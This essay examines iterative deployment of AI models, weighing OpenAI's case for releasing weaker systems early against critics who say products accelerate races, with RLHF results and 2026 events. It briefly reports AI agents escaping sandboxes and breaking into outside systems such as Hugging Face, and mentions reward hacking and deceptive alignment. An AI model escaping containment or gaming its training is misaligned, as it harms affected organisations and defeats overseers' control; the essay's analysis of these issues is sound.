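# Releasing weaker AI models early as a safety strategy: the case for it, the case against it, and the evidence

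## What early release means and how it became a safety argument

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger AI models and using lessons from each one to prepare the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, popularized the term and considers the practice part of both its safety work and its business. Supporters think the arrival of powerful AI will go better if the public already has experience with weaker versions. Critics think these releases have sped up the development of powerful AI.

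Supporters of early release argue that it makes AI safer, although a manufacturer that finds faults in a product would ordinarily hold it back for the sake of safety. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it published a list of the faults it had found (OpenAI, 2022). The chatbot sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong or nonsensical answers, and it could fail on a question that it answered correctly after a slight rewording. It was long-winded, usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous request instead of asking, and sometimes complied with harmful instructions. In the same announcement, under the heading "Iterative deployment", OpenAI presented the launch as the latest step in releasing "increasingly safe and useful AI systems". ChatGPT was free at first, and paid versions followed. To find problems it had not yet noticed, OpenAI asked users to report bad outputs and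 ran a feedback contest that offered up to $500 in credits.

The argument depends on how one expects AI to develop. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in a single leap. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, this meant developers could only practice for that leap, which they did by treating each current system with more caution than its power seemed to warrant. OpenAI cites its handling of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. Its former policy lead Miles Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally too (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the current system is the best available source of lessons about the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

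In an essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a plan made "in a vacuum" is likely to be wrong too. It concluded that a developer should release less powerful versions first, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that the balance of benefits and harms could shift if releases came to empower malicious actors, disrupt society or accelerate an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

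OpenAI has called the ChatGPT launch a Rorschach test for the field, because people who expected AI to advance in a sudden leap saw a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. This division is a little too simple, since someone can expect steady progress and still object that ChatGPT sped it up.

### Four acts under one word

Much of the debate uses "release" or "deployment" loosely, for any of four things that a developer might do:

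- Training a stronger model. The developer spends computing power on a new model whose abilities exceed those of earlier ones. Nobody outside the company need ever see it.
- Making an existing model usable. The developer takes a model that it already has and adjusts it, or gives it a better interface, until ordinary people can get work out of it.
- Selling the model. The developer opens it to the public, for a fee or free of charge, but keeps it on computers under its own control, where it can watch how people use the model, change it or withdraw it.
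- Publishing the weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer, alter it and keep it for good.

The argument for early release mainly concerns making models usable and selling them. A person can approve of the ChatGPT launch without wanting companies to train larger models as fast as they can or give the weights away. OpenAI treats sharing weights as a separate decision, and says a developer should first consider how a malicious party could modify the model, for instance by training it further. These activities may not stay separate in practice, because the income from selling one model can pay for training another.

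Use by a developer's own staff falls between training and sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend) and monitors it closely. It adds protection against large-scale misuse when it deploys the model externally. Limited release, as used below, means giving a model only to staff or selected outside users, with monitoring, before or instead of public sale.

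### How text predictors became products

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web. At this stage the model is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of them.

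OpenAI's GPT-3 was a predictor of this kind, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The company's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

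The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The method was affordable because the reward model replaced the contractors in this last step, so people had to supply only tens of thousands of judgements.

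The main result was that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic output when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. It could still ignore an instruction, invent facts or miss a false premise in a question. Its scores on some standard language tests also fell, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training back in.

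These results measure preference and do not show that the small model knew more than the large one. The small model's answers were more often the kind of thing the user had asked for. The contractors who scored the models were mostly the same people whose rankings had been used to train them, which could have biased their scores. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with contractors who had supplied no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

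InstructGPT was also an early case of one release supplying data for the next. For the first version, contractors had to write the prompts themselves, because customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3. After that, most prompts came from customers trying an early InstructGPT on a web page OpenAI provided. Almost half of the requests in one resulting dataset were for open-ended writing. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, each tuned on a public collection of language tasks, and tested all three on customers' prompts. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, and the other two won 27% and 30%. The public collections were a poor guide to what people wanted from a language model, and customers' requests were better. But OpenAI learned this from customers of its API (the channel through which programmers connect their own software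 to a model), months before it had a mass-market product.

OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT for conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, recast as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, as before. In the launch announcement, OpenAI compared the two systems' replies to a trick request to tell about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply accepted the premise and described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT's reply stated that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to treat the visit as hypothetical.

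OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the launch. AIwire (2022), reporting on the launch, noted that the company had not previously announced GPT-3.5. In terms of the four acts, the launch made an existing model usable and opened it to the public. The costly training was already over, and OpenAI did not publish the weights.

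### Timelines, takeoff and overhang

Three terms recur throughout the debate.

A timeline is the time left until AI reaches a stated level, such as human-level general ability. If a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2042, their timeline was twenty years. A burst of investment that moved the expected date to 2035 would shorten that timeline by seven years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for elections, new laws and several rounds of safety research, while a ten-day takeoff would leave time for almost nothing. Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, so AI might reach human level soon and then improve slowly, or reach it late and then improve quickly.

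An overhang is a stock of unused resources that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities once someone uses them. For example, a company might own a hundred thousand advanced chips but train its models on only a thousand. If it started using the rest, its next model might be far stronger than outsiders expected. Money, methods and unnoticed abilities can accumulate in the same way.

With these terms the two positions are short to state. Supporters of early release claim three benefits:

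- Putting abilities to use as they appear leaves a smaller overhang, and so less material for a sudden jump.
- A gradual arrival gives people, institutions and lawmakers time to adapt while the stakes are still fairly low.
- Real use produces evidence about alignment, which developers can apply to the next and stronger model.

The main argument against releasing weaker models early is that successful products attract investment and competitors, which speed up the development of stronger models and leave less time to make them safe.

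### Practice in December 2026

Public use long ago became too widespread to count as a trial. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. CTV News reported that OpenAI had passed one billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT, its first consumer product.

Some of the learning now comes from models the public cannot use. In July 2026 OpenAI described giving some of its staff a model built to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. OpenAI did learn from use,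 but the users were employees and the model was not on sale, so the episode supports limited release at least as well as it supports releasing products early.

Developers have also begun to discuss the speed of training itself. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company must keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hours earlier, the rival developer Anthropic had announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted the time mainly to better secure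 the model's weights and improve its alignment.

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold stronger models than the ones they sell. On 5 December 2026 they disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the United States government first. They withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

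## The case for releasing weaker models early

Sam Altman published the best-known version of the case in February 2023, three months after the ChatGPT launch. It appeared in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay in which OpenAI warned against having only one shot to get AGI right. Altman did not write it as a formal argument, but his reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: Society cannot stop the development of AGI forever and should not want to, because the potential benefits are so great.
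- Premise 2: Nobody can foresee the path of the technology well enough to settle the important decisions in advance.
- Premise 3: People, policymakers and institutions need time, and some direct experience of AI, before they can understand it, adjust the economy to it and regulate it.
- Premise 4: Mistakes with weaker systems cost less than mistakes with stronger ones.
- Conclusion: Developers should release successively more powerful systems as they build them, and learn from each one.

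The first three premises stay close to Altman's wording. The fourth is my interpretation of his remark that people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low", but the argument depends mostly on it.

Releasing weak models early to learn from their mistakes makes sense only if those mistakes are serious enough for developers to learn much from them but can't do irreparable harm.

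Altman also gave a reason specific to safety research, writing that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He rejected the idea that safety and capability are separate subjects. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. Whether it does would be a good test of the strategy, but he proposed no way to measure either kind of progress.

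### The exit clause

Altman promised that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits, but he set no threshold and did not say who would judge. One of his examples of harm was accelerating an unsafe race, which critics said ChatGPT had done. Anyone who agreed with them could conclude that the harms already outweighed the benefits before Altman published the promise.

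The clause makes more sense alongside the other restraints Altman proposed in the essay. He wanted independent audits before new systems were released and, at some point, independent review before training began. He suggested that the most advanced developers might also agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He called for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, and he thought major governments should have information about the largest runs.

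He also pointed to OpenAI's structure. Its charter committed it to helping other organizations with safety in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them. A cap on shareholders' returns limited the incentive to take catastrophic risks for profit, and the governing nonprofit could override commercial interests.

The plan was to release models fairly freely while they were weak and to slow down as they became dangerous. Altman expected to need to slow down, because AI that speeds up its own development could make the last stages of the transition fast even if the early ones were slow.

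### Why "short and slow" might be safest

In a footnote, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | AGI comes soon, then improves gradually. Altman and many of his colleagues thought this the safest. | AGI comes soon, then quickly far surpasses people. |
| Long timelines | AGI comes late, then improves gradually. | AGI comes late, then quickly far surpasses people. |

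In 2023, two writers with no connection to OpenAI tried to state its case for early AGI with a slow takeoff as strongly as they could. They read it as claiming that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Late AGI with a slow takeoff would give people just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it, and the writers accepted that it would be better in the abstract. But nobody can simply choose both when AGI arrives and how fast the takeoff is.

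An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that with a slow takeoff, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if timelines are long and 70% if they are short. With a fast takeoff, the chances are 30% and 20%. Waiting then adds ten percentage points whichever kind of takeoff occurs. But suppose also that a slow takeoff has a 40% chance if AGI comes late and an 80% chance if it comes soon. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 50% with long timelines and 60% with short ones, so hurrying is better in this example.

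The result depends on how strongly the timeline affects the speed of takeoff. In this example, hurrying is better only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff from 40% to more than 60%. Altman gave no figures, and someone could accept every step of his reasoning and still think the effect is too small to justify hurrying.

The first of his two reasons for expecting an effect was that coordination seemed easier with short timelines. The two outside writers elaborated that in 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier, and most acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Training took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, some less cautious, and an agreement between Western and Chinese developers would be harder to reach.

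Altman's second reason was compute overhang, meaning computing power that is available but unused. If AI developers stopped work for ten years while chipmakers carried on, the first AGI might need only a small share of the world's chips, and its owner could multiply its computing power almost at once. If the first AGI instead needed nearly all the chips anyone could assemble, any further increase would have to wait for new factories and data centers.

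### From a slow takeoff to a safe one

Even if short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, supporters still have to show that a slower takeoff is worth having less time before it. Outside writers thought OpenAI must also believe that a month during takeoff is more valuable than a month before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and legislators, who tend to respond to events, would have events to respond to. The public would have more chances to learn to use AI well and resist its harmful effects.

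The size of each advance matters as well as the speed of progress, because researchers can use an existing model to help align one that is only somewhat stronger. Proponents hope that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI assistants that did much of the work. These assistants would not have to be dangerously capable. After a sudden jump in capability, researchers would have to control a much stronger system with help from a much weaker one.

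The two writers also argued that releasing a model can make change smoother for society without making any model stronger. If a company holds back a model, another company may release something similar a little later. In the meantime, models in the laboratory keep improving while those in public use do not, so the public eventually faces a larger jump in ability. The writers acknowledged that early release works only if the developer is reasonably confident that the particular model is safe.

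They did not fully accept their own case. They were least sure of its last step, that developers could get through a fast-approaching but gradual takeoff safely, since that depends on how hard alignment is and on the leading companies agreeing to slow down once tests reveal a dangerous ability.

### Christiano's argument against holding back

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, made a separate argument in January 2023. He was defending his research, rather than a product launch, against critics who said RLHF made models more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer.

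Christiano began the work because he thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they favor. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find consequences hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought even the basic method needed too much human effort to be practical, so they had little interest in its deeper faults. He hoped that making it work would get them to study what would go wrong next.

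His reply to the charge of acceleration was that withholding RLHF creates an overhang of its own:

1. Without such training, people find a model less useful than its underlying abilities would allow, and they underestimate AI.
2. Progress is slower for a while, because fewer people see a reason to invest in it.
3. Someone applies the method eventually. Christiano thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of it.
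4. People then discover that they were wrong about AI, and change comes faster and more abruptly than it would have done.

The InstructGPT results fit the first step fairly well because they showed that the original GPT-3 was a poor guide to how useful language models could be.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. If developers hold back now, they can increase their spending faster later because they start from a lower level. He would rather the training run that produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company that spent $1 billion might manage to spend ten times more the following year, but one that spent $10 billion would struggle to.

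He also thought the great majority of effective safety work would come once people had systems much closer to posing a danger. Researchers could then study reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to train it, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. If he is right, an extra year with harmless models would help safety research less than it seems.

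Christiano expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of delay but not all of it, a weaker conclusion than some uses of his argument suggest. He argued that RLHF had done good overall partly because it helped research directly, by solving a real problem, teaching people how to put alignment ideas into practice, and supplying parts for more ambitious methods. He did not regard all work on RLHF as safety work, and thought researchers should show that each project addressed an important failure.

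He did not endorse the ChatGPT launch either. He thought it had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models had fallen far behind what the models could do, and he expected that gap to close anyway, probably with the release of GPT-4. He still considered it reasonable to view the launch as a very destructive decision. His argument is strongest for making existing models usable, and someone could accept it while objecting to the timing, publicity or commercial terms of a particular release.

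### Three reasons to move quickly now

A gradual transition does not by itself require moving quickly. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander, a blogger who had criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, tried to supply the missing reasons for speed. He pieced the reasoning together from debates he had heard, without asking the company. He doubted all three arguments but explained them in more detail than Altman had.

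The first argument concerns a lead over less careful rivals. Suppose the more responsible developers are two years ahead. They can use that lead to slow down at any time, but only once. If they slow down now, researchers get two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things. If they wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers get two more years with systems that might be able to design weapons. The second period is more valuable, so the responsible developers should keep up their speed now and save their lead for later.

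Alexander's second argument resembles Altman's point about compute but concerns methods. He imagined one AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably handle and learn from, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to control. The aim is to make the time between them as long as possible. If researchers find the easy improvements in method now, further progress will depend mainly on buying more computers, which takes time and is visible to others. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers cannot quickly and quietly spend $1 billion. But if researchers haven't found the easy improvements, the weaker AI might discover them itself and reach the higher level before anyone notices.

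The third argument is that moving faster now might leave more time to act on a warning, if the first two arguments are right. At some point an AI may do something frightening enough to persuade governments and companies to act, such as killing a few people with a drone. It would be better for this to happen five years before AI could cause a catastrophe than five months before.

The arguments about leads and methods concern the pace of research, so they could apply to a company that never released a product. They support early release only if products fund the research or keep the company ahead. The warning argument depends more directly on release, because more people will encounter a model's failures if more people use it, though an alarming failure might also occur during internal testing.

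As Alexander pointed out, releasing weaker models early helps only if moving faster now gives more time later, if that time is worth what is lost by moving faster, and if companies and governments use it well.

### How OpenAI's account changed

By March 2025 OpenAI had turned the argument of the 2023 essay into a general principle, that safety is a science in which developers learn from real use as well as from theory. It sorted failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society, and expected to learn something about each from deployment. It also acknowledged that lessons from earlier models or other training methods were "useful but not definitive" for future systems, so each model may only partly prepare developers for the next.

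In its 2023 exit clause, OpenAI had promised to change its plans but had not said how. Two years later, it described what it might do if a model became too risky. It could test the model in a secure setting, confine it to a restricted environment or offer it only to trusted users. It might even keep the AI to itself and release the tools or technologies that the AI had developed. OpenAI still gave no firm point at which it would switch to these alternatives.

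In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) gave iterative deployment a broader purpose in April 2026 by placing it under resilience, the ability of society as a whole to withstand the risks of AI. One of his examples was that some future models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. A developer cannot remove that danger by making its own model safe, so society needs defenses that work against many pathogens. Likewise, as models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

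Early release is still meant to help the developer learn from users, as it was in 2023, but now it is also meant to give everyone else time to build defenses. Altman wrote that this was not OpenAI's "only safety strategy", and that the company must also build safe systems and continue its technical alignment work. OpenAI's 2025 statement had already described several layers of protection, but Altman now also expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious problems together before OpenAI went any further.

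OpenAI also changed its account of its caution over GPT-2. Altman called the worry about releasing that model's weights "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment. One harmless outcome is weak evidence for a general policy, especially one that will have to cover much stronger models.

Another argument, that distributing AI widely is safer than concentrating it, became more prominent in 2026. In a speech early that year, Altman warned that concentrating AI in one company or country could be ruinous, and named iterative deployment among his guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* described a future of widely distributed power as safer because more of the world could help build resilience. Altman returned to the theme in an August interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices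 fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), saying that "Society and the model will evolve together."

Early release would give more people the use of a powerful technology. This benefit does not depend on overhangs or on the developer learning anything from the release, including about alignment. It is also a reason against limited release, which would give a selected few abilities that everyone else lacked. But using a model through a company's website is a weak form of power, because the company can still change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.

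### The defense after the incidents of 2026

Altman said of the record that "it has gone better than people thought it was going to go," while acknowledging that the challenge grows as models become more capable (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, September 2026). In October, pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development, he argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, 2026). He said the world should not accept catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, 2026). This distinction reflects premise 4, that small harms are tolerable if they help people avoid large ones.

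OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of several organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called the incidents lessons and defended iterative deployment at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit on 18 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026). He said facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe.

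The Hugging Face break-in is an uncertain example of his point. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. OpenAI learned something from its agents' contact with the real world, but that contact was unintended and did not result from a product release.

Altman said the moment called for more caution. "The race dynamic in the fog of war, I think, is a bad thing," he said, according to *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026). He also wanted companies to coordinate and moderate the pace of development, according to *OpenAI 代理爆入侵事件 奧特曼親上火線辯護安全策略* (林, 2026). He expected critics to call this an attempt to shut out competitors through regulation.

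Twelve days later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence that would require developers to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI favored measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not propose a level for the first limit or decide who would check compliance.

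OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a leading developer will slow down when it sees a danger, as the 2023 plan required. But OpenAI also called for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which shows that it would find it hard to keep slowing down alone.

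### What would have to be true

The three claimed benefits do not stand or fall together. Each depends on its own conditions.

For early release to leave a smaller overhang:

- The abilities or resources in question would otherwise pile up and come into use suddenly.
- Release uses up more of the overhang than it creates, for instance by attracting money for new chips.
- The speed of takeoff depends substantially on such overhangs, and not mainly on how quickly AI can improve itself.

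For early release to give society useful time to adapt:

- Weaker models resemble later ones closely enough for people to prepare for the right problems.
- The interval between releases is long enough for institutions to respond, and they do respond.
- The time gained by starting to adapt sooner exceeds any time lost because products bring powerful AI closer.

For early release to improve alignment:

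- Important failures appear in weaker models while they are still correctable, and people can detect them.
- What developers learn from those failures carries over to stronger models with different training.
- Developers act on the lessons before they build or release the next model, even when that costs them money or a lead.
- Public use reveals failures that staff, testers and a limited group of outside users would have missed.

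## The case that early products cost safety time

Critics of early release seldom claim that ChatGPT itself did much damage. They object to its effect on the calendar. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument, which has five steps:

1. A developer turns a model into a product that ordinary people find useful.
2. The product brings in money and attention, and investors and other companies see what such models are worth.
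3. Rivals enter the market or bring their own launches forward.
4. With more money, people and computers at work, research speeds up and dangerous AI arrives sooner.
5. Alignment research and lawmaking do not speed up by as much, so less of the work needed to make AI safe is complete when it matters.

The argument also assumes that early products speed up safety work less than they speed up AI development. Successful products draw people into alignment research and bring AI to the attention of legislators. If safety work sped up in proportion to everything else, a shorter timeline would not reduce the amount that gets done. Critics have some reason to doubt that it does, since a legislature cannot pass laws five times faster because an industry has five times the money.

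In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his March 2023 reply to Altman, Scott Alexander wrote that fun chatbots "burn timeline". Researchers have to learn to control AI before it reaches a dangerous level, and a burst of investment could cut the time they have from twenty years to eight, even if no chatbot ever hurt anyone. Alexander was answering the objection that AI, unlike global warming, does no serious harm until it reaches that level, so companies can build harmless chatbots now and start worrying later. He took the twenty- and eight-year figures from a shift in public forecasts that he thought was probably an overreaction.

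### What the ChatGPT launch set off

Helen Toner gave a well-known account of the second and third steps while she was on OpenAI's board. It appears in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published in October 2023 by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University where she also worked. The paper is mostly about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, and it discusses ChatGPT in a case study of AI developers.

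Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". Other customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which was presumably why OpenAI did not publish the kind of detailed safety testing that it later published for GPT-4. But the launch alarmed the large technology companies, and competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google created a fast track called the "green lane". Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked a lot like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

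They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which gave up possible revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. They credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" (quoted in Orland, 2023). The word "appeared" is fair, because a fast track for reviews is good evidence that a company hurried its products but weaker evidence that it also sped up the research behind them.

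People can make this complaint without worrying about superintelligence. Sarah Myers West, who wants attention on the harms AI already causes, also described a "race to the bottom" in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. She feared that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, acknowledged an "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.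 It described its forecasting method as experimental, and reported the direction of the effects but not their size.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on AI. The launch also brought OpenAI capital and helped turn it into a product company. He thought these effects had little to do with whether AI advances steadily, and added that releasing models the moment they are ready sets a precedent for other companies.

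### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Supporters reply that a product like ChatGPT was coming whatever OpenAI did. Anthropic already had Claude, and Christiano expected GPT-4 to show people what language models could do even without ChatGPT. If a rival would have launched a month later, OpenAI's launch reduced the time for safety work by about a month at most. Even Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and was one of the launch's firmest critics, estimated the lost time in weeks.

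This reply gives a reason to think that one launch did limited damage, but it doesn't excuse the launch. Even if something was bound to happen, a launch can make it happen sooner, and Google's need for a fast track suggests that it would otherwise have moved more slowly. Every developer can also make the same excuse by pointing to the others. If ten companies each bring the date forward by a month because someone else would have done it, the months may add up.

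One can also doubt that the technology would have arrived at about the same time anyway. Three weeks after ChatGPT launched, Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples included nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some technologies are delayed without anyone holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mold in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

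Most of these cases involved regulators or a strong stigma, and a company launching a chatbot in 2022 faced little of either. Grace's examples suggest that a slower path was possible, but they are weak evidence that Google or Meta would have taken it.

### More companies, and less careful ones

Habryka worried even more about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the specialized laboratories then leading the field. He also thought regulation would be much harder to establish once both companies had invested heavily in AI.

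One of Altman's arguments for hurrying is that coordination is easier while only a few developers are at the frontier. A product that draws in more developers makes coordination harder, which weakens this argument.

Habryka's prediction about regulation is less certain. One person who replied to him pointed out that huge companies often favor rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot, and that sudden breakthroughs can make the public want regulation. China's response to ChatGPT gives some support to both views. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China prioritized economic stimulus and flexible regulation after the launch to help its companies catch up. Then the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reached the global frontier in early 2025, and China's newly confident leaders promised to create and improve AI laws. So falling behind did lead China to loosen its rules, but perhaps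 only for a couple of years.

### What real gradualism would look like

Alexander replied to Altman that anyone who really wanted a gradual transition would release one model, then wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing the next. After ChatGPT, OpenAI helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, although, according to Alexander, nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these systems.

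Taken literally, Alexander's rule would never permit a second release, because society never fully adapts to anything. A usable version would need to allow the next release once some condition was met, such as fixing the serious faults that users found in the last model. But his main point still holds. OpenAI defended short gaps between releases by citing the benefits of gradual adaptation, which are a reason for longer gaps.

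Supporters answer that if a company keeps training in private, long gaps between releases lead to larger jumps in capability and leave a few people with access to capabilities that nobody else knows about. Alexander granted that OpenAI was gradualist in the limited sense that it was not doing years of secret research and then releasing everything at once, but he thought many plans were better than either doing that or going at full speed. The objection about secrecy is strong against a company that stops releasing models but keeps training stronger ones, and much weaker against a company that slows down both releases and training.

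### Whether the lost time comes back

Some supporters accept that early products use up time for safety work, but argue that they add time later, when it is more useful. Alexander thought this worked only under three conditions, and he doubted all of them.

A developer that hurries now to build a lead recovers the lost time only if it keeps the lead until it is needed, and recent leads had been short. DeepMind had expected to lead the field, but OpenAI caught up with it. Within months of OpenAI's GPT models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Much smaller companies released Stable Diffusion and Midjourney within months of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. Alexander concluded that this research had moved everyone forward together and given nobody a commanding lead. These are a few cases from a young industry, and a lead of a few months might be worth more once AI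 speeds up its own development, but people who argue for saving a lead usually assume it will be years long.

The case for early release also depends on a little time later being worth a lot of time now. Christiano thought it was, but the alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to said they already had plenty to work on and would rather understand existing models before the next ones arrived. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did. This is an informal sample, but it comes from the people the extra time was supposed to help.

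Finally, the strategy requires companies to use their lead at the end for safety work instead of lucrative products, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. There are some encouraging signs. *Altman, Musk Back Amodei’s AI Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development at the frontier in September 2026, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. But these appeals for help suggest that the companies can't easily slow down by themselves.

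Grace made a similar point about arguments for speed in general. She listed several, including smoother progress and the greater value of later safety work, and thought each was plausible but also plausibly wrong. She argued that hurrying helps only if a specific theory is right and does great harm if that theory is wrong, while slowing a dangerous technology makes sense under many theories. The less someone has thought about the question, she said, the more they should favor a plan that doesn't depend on one theory.

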